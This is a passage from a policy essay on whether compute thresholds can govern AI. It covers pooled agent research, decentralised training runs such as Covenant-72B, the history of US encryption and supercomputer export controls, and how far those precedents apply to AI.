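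The largest gain that BestHub lists is 0.007 bits per byte, from halving the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. Better starting values for some parameters, along with related changes, gave another 0.004. One agent measured random variation over 100 runs and found that scores differed by about 0.002. If that is a standard deviation, the luckiest of 2,300 runs of identical code would beat the average by about 0.007, as much as the largest gain. That gain is probably real anyway, because Karpathy's agent had made the same change, but many of the smaller ones may be noise.

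Some agents took on checking others' results, but BestHub does not report how many held up. A developer of the project wrote on Hacker News that anyone could reproduce a score from the published code in five minutes. Another user tried to look at the code and found that the links were broken. Scores are also comparable only when a file is rerun on similar hardware, and participants used everything from rented chips to an old gaming PC.

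A company called Hyperspace ran a similar project on its peer-to-peer network. Hyperspace's *AGI* reports that 35 agents ran 333 experiments on the night of 8 March 2026, training small language models on astrophysics papers. The best agent, which used an H100, reached a loss of 0.9966, and the runner-up, on an ordinary processor, reached 2.5086. These scores may not be comparable, because machines without an Nvidia GPU fell back on different training software. The results table also lists 564 runs for the winner, more than the 333 reported for the whole network that night. Hyperspace warns that it did not test the results for statistical significance.

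By April, Hyperspace claimed 660 agents and 27,247 experiments. The experiments cover five fields, including stock trading and web search, and the count for model training was 1,369, the same as in March. A proposed rewrite of Hyperspace's page includes instructions for rerunning an experiment and a warning against trusting results from fewer than ten runs.

VentureBeat reported that Hyperspace's agents took 17 hours to rediscover techniques that took human researchers nearly eight years to develop, such as RMSNorm, a form of normalisation. But RMSNorm is described in language models' training data, so this is closer to recall than discovery. Sharing did spread ideas quickly. After one agent reported success with a known rule for choosing starting values, 23 others adopted it within hours, though a lucky result would spread just as fast.

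Agents in a pool also tend to come up with similar ideas. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, set several language models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun and reported that they "all find similar ideas" and differ mainly in how they run experiments. Eighty volunteers whose agents use the same few models will therefore test far fewer than eighty different approaches.

Better records can reduce the waste. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou et al., 2026) describes a system at Nvidia that stores every result permanently, shows whether another agent has verified it, and recommends neglected ideas. Over nearly 12 days, 13 agents used it to set the parameters of a 120-million-parameter model without training, by borrowing from 141 existing models. They made 1,703 contributions and lowered the model's score from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte, closing 62 per cent of the gap to a trained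 model of similar size. The result cannot be compared with the volunteers' because the task was too different, but it shows that a small group of agents can keep building on each other's work without a central planner.

Each experiment still has to fit on one machine, however many join the pool. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) had to adapt Karpathy's task to run it on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. A pool of 80 RTX 5090s could repeat the 1,500 small runs of Lourie and colleagues in about six hours, instead of the 19 days one card would need. Volunteers could therefore study how a method's benefit changes with size much faster than one person can, but they could not run anything like Moonshot's trial of a 53-billion-parameter model. Pooled search therefore helps much more with premise 1 than with premise 2.

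### Why one model is hard to share

When many chips train one model, each usually works on a different batch of text and then exchanges its corrections with the rest, so that every chip's copy of the model stays the same. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, explains that this exchange happens several times a second in a data centre. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, while the dedicated links between H100 chips are about 120,000 times as fast.

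Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), sending and receiving one full set of corrections over a home connection would take about eight days. Training takes about 235,000 sets, so the exchange alone would last about 5,000 years.

Memory is the other obstacle. Every participant in this arrangement holds a complete copy of the model, and at 16 bytes per parameter an RTX 5090 can hold only about 2 billion parameters. Holding one copy of a 72-billion-parameter model would take 36 of these cards.

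### Synchronising less often

The best-known way to reduce the traffic is DiLoCo, which researchers introduced in 2023. Each participant trains its own copy for many steps before exchanging anything. In simplified form, the group then updates the shared parameters θ like this:

θ_new = θ − α × average of (θ − θ_r)

Here θ_r is the parameters that participant r ended up with, and α controls how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of everyone's copies. With 500 steps between exchanges, participants send a five-hundredth as much data as they would by exchanging after every step, and quality fell only slightly in the original experiments.

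The loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies of the model drift apart. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend held up to 10,000 participants, reaching the same result would take six times as many FLOP.

Participants can also compress what they send, by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest corrections. They save whatever they left out and add it to a later exchange, so small corrections still count eventually. None of this solves the memory problem, because every participant still holds the whole model. To solve it, participants have to divide the model's layers among their machines and pass intermediate results from one machine to the next. The company Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and another with 7.5 billion parameters on a network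 of volunteers.

### The largest published runs

The table shows three models that groups trained from scratch over the internet. The compute figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25 per cent. The scores come from the paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

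| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the European threshold | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B was the largest such run as of March 2026, and the only one of the three that people could join without approval. However, each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. About 17 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. INTELLECT-1 also relied on data-centre chips, using up to 112 H100s.

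The organisers of Covenant-72B had to guard against participants who sent useless updates to collect the cryptocurrency rewards. A checking program tested whether each update lowered the model's loss. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helped expose people who copied someone else's work.

Slow connections slowed the run only slightly. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates that they had compressed more than 146-fold. The test's upload speed, 110 megabits a second, was still faster than many homes have. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

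That was not a strong result by 2026 standards. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 40.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, the harder test mentioned earlier, whereas Qwen2.5 32B, which anyone could download in 2024, scored about 70. The test conditions may differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Someone who wants a capable model is still far better off downloading one than joining a run like this.

Prime Intellect, which organised INTELLECT-1, has since moved towards post-training. For INTELLECT-2 it used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Most of them generated attempts at problems, which other machines used for training. Generating attempts suits scattered hardware, because a machine can keep working with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and running a model takes much less memory than training it. Gaming cards are therefore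 more useful for this work than for pre-training, though the group has to start from a model that somebody else has trained. For the larger INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster.

### How fast these runs are growing

In December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. It also found that the compute used in such decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will do so this decade, because the organisers would have to find far more chips.

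Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their reports came out 15 months apart. That implies growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the growth in compute for frontier models. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to rely on the 20-fold rate, which includes several years when the projects were tiny.

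### Volunteers and companies

On the cautious estimate of an RTX 5090's speed, a pool would need 4,000 cards to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 40,000 for one of 10^26. These figures exclude losses from infrequent synchronisation, which could multiply the number of cards needed several times over. The 80 agents in autoresearch@home together matched the output of only two cards, on a task that was much easier to share.

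Volunteers have assembled that much hardware before. Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, about as much as 30,000 RTX 5090s on the same estimate. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold but below the American one, in 100 days. But Folding@home gave each computer a separate piece of work, as pooled search does, so it shows how many people might join a popular cause but is little evidence of how well their machines could train one model.

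Paying participants could attract more hardware than relying on goodwill. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Miners bought it because it earns them an income, and a training network would have to offer participants something similar. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds in a simulation that dispersed hardware could in principle train models above the existing thresholds, though costs rise steeply with scale.

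The largest developers have a different reason to spread training out, since a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community runs over the internet from runs in which one company links several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Regulators could easily find those sites. Epoch AI doesn't expect the largest developers to train over the ordinary internet, because their own data centres are more efficient.

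That leaves smaller companies that can persuade or pay the owners of data-centre chips to take part. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, is one. It chose the model's design, prepared the training text and published the result under its own name, so a regulator would know whom to contact even though the chips belonged to dozens of other people. A single gaming card would not have met the hardware requirement to join.

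## Cryptography export controls and why they were given up

A regulator can find a company that trains a model on other people's chips, but the training method is text that anyone can copy. The United States tried to control a technique of this kind for about fifty years by restricting exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. It kept the restrictions long after encryption had become software that ran on any home computer.

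### Keys and their length

A program encrypts a message by combining it with a key, a string of ones and zeros (bits) that works like a password. The recipient uses the key to recover the original. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key, and if the encryption method is well designed, no other attack is much faster. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as finding a 40-bit one.

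The table shows the key lengths that mattered in the American dispute. The last column is based on the speed of a code-breaking machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built in 1998. According to EFF, the machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Where it appeared | Time for EFF's machine to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Limit for easy export from 1992 | 12 seconds |
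| 56 bits | US government standard from 1977; easier export from September 1998 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | International limit for mass-market products, agreed in 1998 | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | The government's Clipper chip | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | What customers wanted by the late 1990s | About 10^20 years |

These lengths apply to methods in which both people share one secret key. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on such a key over an open line, needs much longer numbers for the same strength.

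### Why encryption counted as a munition

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) traces the export rules to the period after the Second World War, when almost everyone who bought encryption equipment worked for a government or an army. The State Department put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and military radar, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and it expected to lose access to many of them if good encryption spread. By the 1990s the list included all cryptographic systems and software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997).

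An exporter of munitions needed approval for each sale and had to name the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a software company that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer would be. Officials could also refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get the same product from another country. The Commerce Department, which controlled goods with both civilian and military uses, had milder rules and took foreign supply into account.

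Encryption became a subject of public research in the 1970s, when IBM engineers developed what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit method in the table, and academics invented public-key cryptography. The government first tried to restrain the research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily show their papers to the agency.

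Officials had far more success controlling products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. A separate, stronger version for Americans would have cost more, caused compatibility problems, and shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Most companies therefore sold weak encryption, or none, to everybody. In this way the government weakened encryption inside the United States without asking Congress to restrict it there.

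### The 40-bit limit, PGP and Clipper

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on quicker export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. At the time, a personal computer could break such a key in about a month by trying every possibility. That was poor protection for a company's product plans, but Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would have hindered the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, which is too little time to break even a short key.

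In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, publicly broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser. He used idle time on ordinary workstations, which showed that 40-bit keys offered no protection against a determined amateur, let alone a foreign government.

Much stronger encryption was already available for free. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, and the government dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

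Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily. A foreign buyer could therefore turn the book back into working software. The government did not try to stop publication. Diffie and Landau suggest that the book was part of the reason the investigation ended, because a trial would have required prosecutors to explain why Zimmermann could not put online the same code that a university press could sell in shops.

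The government also promoted strong encryption that it could still read. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, a chip whose encryption method used an 80-bit key and was meant to replace DES. Federal agencies would hold each chip's key in separate parts, which investigators could obtain and combine. Every conversation would begin with a block of data that identified the chip and let investigators recover that conversation's key.

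Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this in 1994. The receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The chips would then encrypt the conversation at full strength, but investigators who intercepted it could not use the block. The government had already adopted Clipper as a standard, but it attracted few users.

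### From the 1996 report to the new rules

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published an 18-month study that Congress had requested. The panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended looser export rules and wrote that products using DES "should be easily exportable". Thirteen of its sixteen experts had security clearances, and so many had worked for the government that opponents of the controls had expected the panel to defend the existing rules.

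The Clinton administration did not follow this advice at once. In late 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, but the officials who handled the licences moved too. It also offered to let companies export DES products fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys. The administration abandoned this arrangement before the two years were up, and in September 1998 it relaxed the rules for products with keys of up to 56 bits.

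By then EFF had shown that 56-bit keys were too short. Its key-search machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999). A key search can be split among volunteers as easily as a pooled search for training methods can.

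The administration lifted export controls on 56-bit products two months after a private group broke the 56-bit encryption standard. Diffie and Landau call this concession "too little, too late". By then, customers wanted 128-bit encryption, which cost no more to build into a product.

The United States also pressed other countries to adopt similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. But each country could decide how to apply the agreement, and European governments soon had a reason to depart from American policy. A report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies,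 and governments that had disagreed about encryption now all wanted more encryption.

In Congress, a bill to free encryption exports passed all five committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to a vote of the full House. On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which let it keep control of the rules. The new regulations took effect on 14 January 2000:

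- Key length was no longer a major factor in deciding what a company could export.
- A company could export a retail product after one government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days.
- People who published open-source encryption code online only had to notify the government.
- Sales to foreign governments, and products for protecting large communications networks, remained under tighter control.

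In June 2000 the European Union ended encryption controls on trade among its members and with close partners. The United States dropped its licence requirement for the same countries a month later.

### Source code in court

While the administration was changing its policy, three Americans were suing over the rules. All three argued that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. None of the cases ended in a final ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional.

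Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged the export rules for treating printed code differently from code on disk. In 1994 he asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contains source code for several strong encryption methods. The department had no objection. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

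In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld that decision. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covers source code. He thought the government was restricting the disk because it made encryption easier, regardless of the ideas the code expressed, so the restriction needed only to serve an important interest without going further than necessary. Karn argued that it served no purpose because the same methods were already available abroad. Richey refused to consider this argument because doing so would have meant second-guessing the President on foreign policy.

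An appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997 without deciding the constitutional question, because the Commerce Department had taken over the rules. In February 1999 another judge ordered a hearing on whether producing a working program from the disk was materially different from producing one from the book. The new regulations then made the code freely exportable, and Karn agreed to let the court dismiss the case. "For all practical purposes I got everything I wanted," Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000).

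Daniel Bernstein brought a broader challenge. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code fills fewer than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a text to a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein designed Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, and at first it also required one for an academic paper about the method.

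Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the district court, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and held that code does not lose its protection just because it can also operate a computer.

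The majority held that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it required permission before publication and lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, they could delay a decision indefinitely, and a rejected applicant could not appeal to a court. The majority emphasised that its holding was narrow and did not cover all software. It gave no opinion on whether object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, is expressive.

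Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but argued that most people want encryption code so they can encrypt messages, and that exporting it was therefore more like supplying a tool than speaking. He would have let Bernstein claim that the rules violated his own rights, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

The majority's opinion lasted less than five months and is not a binding precedent. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after Gore's announcement, the court voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion, according to the order in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case returned to the district court. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules.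 The judge relied on those promises to dismiss the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003).

The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, was a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on a website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for an electronic copy. In 1998 a district judge ruled that the First Amendment did not protect the code, because its function outweighed anything it expressed.

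In April 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, overturned that ruling. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) holds that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court did not strike down the export controls. It accepted that national security can justify restricting such speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would actually reduce it. The judges then sent the case back for a decision on the January 2000 regulations.

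Junger settled before that decision because continuing would have put the appeals court's ruling at risk, he said in a statement quoted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. That ruling became the leading American case on source code as speech, although it leaves open how much the government may restrict such speech. A judge could follow *Junger* in treating code as protected and still uphold an export rule, much as Richey did in Karn's case.

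### Why the government gave in

Commercial pressure was probably the main reason the controls ended. The internet created a large market for secure communication, and companies in Europe and Asia were ready to supply it if American ones could not. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The new rules fit this explanation, since they freed the retail products that American companies most wanted to sell while keeping more control over sales to foreign governments.

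Free software made the controls harder to enforce. Licensing works best when one company owns a product and can apply for permission, but volunteers in several countries often develop open-source programs. If Americans left encryption out of an open-source operating system to comply with the rules, foreign programmers could add it. Many researchers and programmers ignored the licence requirement. Even so, the controls on commercial products lasted more than eight years after the release of PGP, a free encryption program that anyone could copy. The controls still had some effect because most people used whatever encryption came with the products they bought.

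The lawsuits mattered less for finished programs, which were most of what companies sold. Bernstein's victory in May 1999 put pressure on the government, and the exemption for published source code helped it avoid a Supreme Court case it feared losing. But the judges had declined to say whether the First Amendment protects finished programs, so their ruling on academic source code did not require the government to let Microsoft export strong encryption.

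The government's own needs were changing too. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which was useful only if it had good security. Support for the controls also weakened inside the government. Officials had defended them in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals increasingly served police who wanted to read a particular suspect's messages with a court order. Diffie and Landau write that the intelligence agencies, which wanted to search foreign communications in bulk, argued for the proposals less strongly as they became less useful for that purpose.

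### How well the controls worked

Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, and Landau both opposed the controls, but they conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It delayed encryption that worked automatically in ordinary products, though it did not keep strong encryption from a foreign government with good mathematicians or from anyone willing to install PGP. The delay helped an agency collecting messages in bulk, because most people did not look for extra protection, and anyone who did stood out.

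It is less certain how much of the delay the rules caused. American companies could legally sell strong encryption at home throughout, and Diffie and Landau think the companies would have paid for a separate domestic version if enough customers had asked for one. Encryption was also difficult to build into communication systems, and it was of little use to one person if nobody else had it. Even after the rules changed, only a tiny fraction of the world's communications was encrypted. The controls held back encryption further when demand for security was already weak, and they became much harder to maintain once online commerce increased that demand.

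The export controls mainly harmed people the government had no wish to spy on. Businesses and individuals in the United States used products with weaker encryption because the same products had to be exportable, while criminals and spies could get stronger encryption.

### The weaknesses of 2015

Some of the harm from the export rules appeared fifteen years after they changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, the designers of this system included deliberately weak methods that complied with the export rules. These methods remained in TLS 1.0, the 1999 version of the system, and many websites still accepted them long after anyone needed them.

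In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and other researchers based in Paris announced an attack called FREAK. It has three steps:

1. An attacker who controls part of the network intercepts the browser's request and asks the website for export-grade encryption instead.
2. The website replies with a weak key, and a bug in the browser makes it accept the key even though it never requested one.
3. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or change what passes between them.

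Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade encryption. The affected sites included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the researchers' own university. The share fell to 6.5 per cent as operators disabled it, and browser makers began to fix the bug.

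A related attack, Logjam, exploited export-grade versions of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, one of the first forms of public-key cryptography. These versions used 512-bit numbers, and many servers shared the same ones. After a week of computation on one set of numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. *Imperfect forward secrecy* reports that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and that 82 per cent of vulnerable servers used the same set.

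Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, blames the export rules for damaging the design of these systems badly enough to endanger people who used modern encryption. The rules were not the only cause, because nobody had to support the weak methods after 2000 and FREAK also depended on mistakes by browser programmers. But both attacks forced modern computers to use encryption that designers had weakened to satisfy a 1990s regulation.

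## How far the cryptography comparison holds for AI

AI training methods resemble encryption programs in that researchers publish both, and the code is often short. A single programmer released the encryption program PGP, and the Muon optimizer came out of a public contest. Foreign suppliers can also provide either one when American rules restrict American suppliers, as Moonshot and DeepSeek could today with training methods.

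Encryption and more efficient training methods benefit their users very differently. PGP worked as well on a home computer as on a government one. Moving from a 56-bit key to a 128-bit key multiplies an attacker's work by 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, and adds almost no computation for the user. A training method with a compute multiplier of 2 has only the same effect as doubling the hardware. Someone with one graphics card who downloads it gets the equivalent of two, while a laboratory with 100,000 chips gets the equivalent of 200,000.

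A released model is more like PGP, because its users don't need the hardware that trained it.

| | Encryption program | Training method | Released model | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Billions of dollars for the largest |
| Hardware for the full benefit | Any computer | A frontier cluster | One gaming card to a few dozen data-centre chips | The cluster itself |
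| Can a government recover it? | No | No | No | Yes |

The history therefore counts strongly against controlling algorithms and released models, but only weakly against controlling large clusters. It also gives less support than it seems to for the hope that controls on methods would at least cause delay. The encryption rules could help the NSA even though determined people installed PGP, because the agency wanted to read communications in bulk. But a rule against dangerous models could fail if a single determined group evaded it.

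A government has more control over a model before its parameters are released. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and that international access to Fable returned on 1 July. The order worked, crudely, because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. In mid-July Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its parameters by the end of the month. No such order could withdraw the model once its parameters were public.

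### Writers on both sides

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made the comparison before any government had adopted a compute threshold for AI. It notes that AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses. It treats the encryption controls as a mistake to learn from. The point about hardware is much weaker now, because frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips.

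Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle against software people can copy for almost nothing, and they apply it to open-weight models. They add that experts take their knowledge with them when they move abroad. Their GPS precedent is more relevant to hardware. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China paid for their own satellite systems. Chip controls give other countries a similar reason to make their own chips.

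The broadest objection is from Mueller, a critic quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require control over all networked computers. That would be true if people could train dangerous models on scattered ordinary machines, but the largest published training run over the internet used about 5 per cent of the European threshold, and its participants needed data-centre chips.

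Supporters of compute controls prefer to compare advanced AI chips to enriched uranium, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat the two alike. Both are physical, expensive and made by few suppliers. But uranium emits radiation that inspectors can detect, and chips do not. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls threefold a year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports compute governance, acknowledges that thresholds will have to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

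*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further in defending thresholds. It describes training across large numbers of home computers as unlikely ever to be feasible, and predicts that developers with more compute will stay ahead and use their stronger models for defence. Governments would then only need to govern the "ever-moving frontier". This depends on defences keeping up, which is doubtful for hospitals and other organisations that are slow to update their software.

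Although *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises centralised AI regulation, it accepts that "There is no frontier AI without frontier compute." *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes how the encryption controls ended but still argues that export controls can work for AI if they focus on training data. Training data seem a poor target, because they are as easy to copy as code.

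### Export limits on fast computers

The United States also restricted exports of fast computers for decades. These rules are a closer precedent for compute thresholds because they applied special controls only to computers above a set performance level.

Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed approval to send almost any computer to a communist country. By then, factories worldwide were making personal computers in the millions, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department began lifting the requirement for them, starting with models that included the IBM PC-XT. Officials focused on supercomputers instead. In 1984, the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest models, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance limit.

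Officials measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. They calculated the figure from a computer's specifications, mainly its operations per second and the length of the numbers it processed, without running any program. MTOPS describe a machine's speed, whereas AI thresholds apply to the total number of operations in a training run, so a slow computer can in principle reach an AI threshold if it runs for long enough.

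The table shows how the limit rose, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The limits from 1996 onwards applied to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, while the earlier ones applied more generally.

| Year | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
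| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit roughly doubled every year because ordinary machines kept catching up with it. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations were too fast to export freely. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

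Buyers sometimes evaded the rules, but governments could still act afterwards. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained IBM computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre. A Chinese military institute that had acquired a Sun computer without a licence returned it to the United States. Nobody could have recovered the foreign copies of PGP this way.

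### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer in August 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450 MHz version's rating as 2,775 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Apple advertised the computer as a supercomputer that the government had classified as a weapon. Steve Jobs said that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations". Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* recalls his remark as a warning against regulating AI by computing power.

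Both claims were exaggerated. The rules covered civilian goods that could have military uses, so a computer on the list was not legally a weapon. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which took effect four weeks before the launch, also let civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China buy computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. But military buyers needed a licence, and for anything above 2,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to notify the government before each sale and give officials ten days to object. A company selling desktop computers to the public could hardly do this for every customer, so the effect may have been close to a ban.

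The government already knew that the 2,000 figure was out of date. In July 1999 the president told Congress that he would raise it to 6,500 because "widespread commercial availability" had made slower machines impossible to control. A 1997 law made him wait about six months, so the change took effect only in January 2000. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The administration also promised to review its policy every six months (Federal Register, 2000).

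This history is evidence against premise 5, that regulators cannot adjust the rules in time. American officials raised the main limit seven times in ten years, and it covered the Power Mac for less than five months. But every change relaxed the rules, as the industry wanted.

### A new measure in 2006

Raising the MTOPS threshold was eventually not enough. A cluster of cheap processors could score as high as a purpose-built supercomputer that was better at some military calculations. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which overstated ordinary chips' usefulness for science by up to a factor of two.

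The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only 64-bit arithmetic. The new measure multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 if it does not. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

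Officials chose that level partly because China had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. Cheap hardware can therefore sometimes do the work of expensive hardware. But training a model on home computers that communicate over the internet is much harder than training it on a cluster like those.

### When is a limit worth having?

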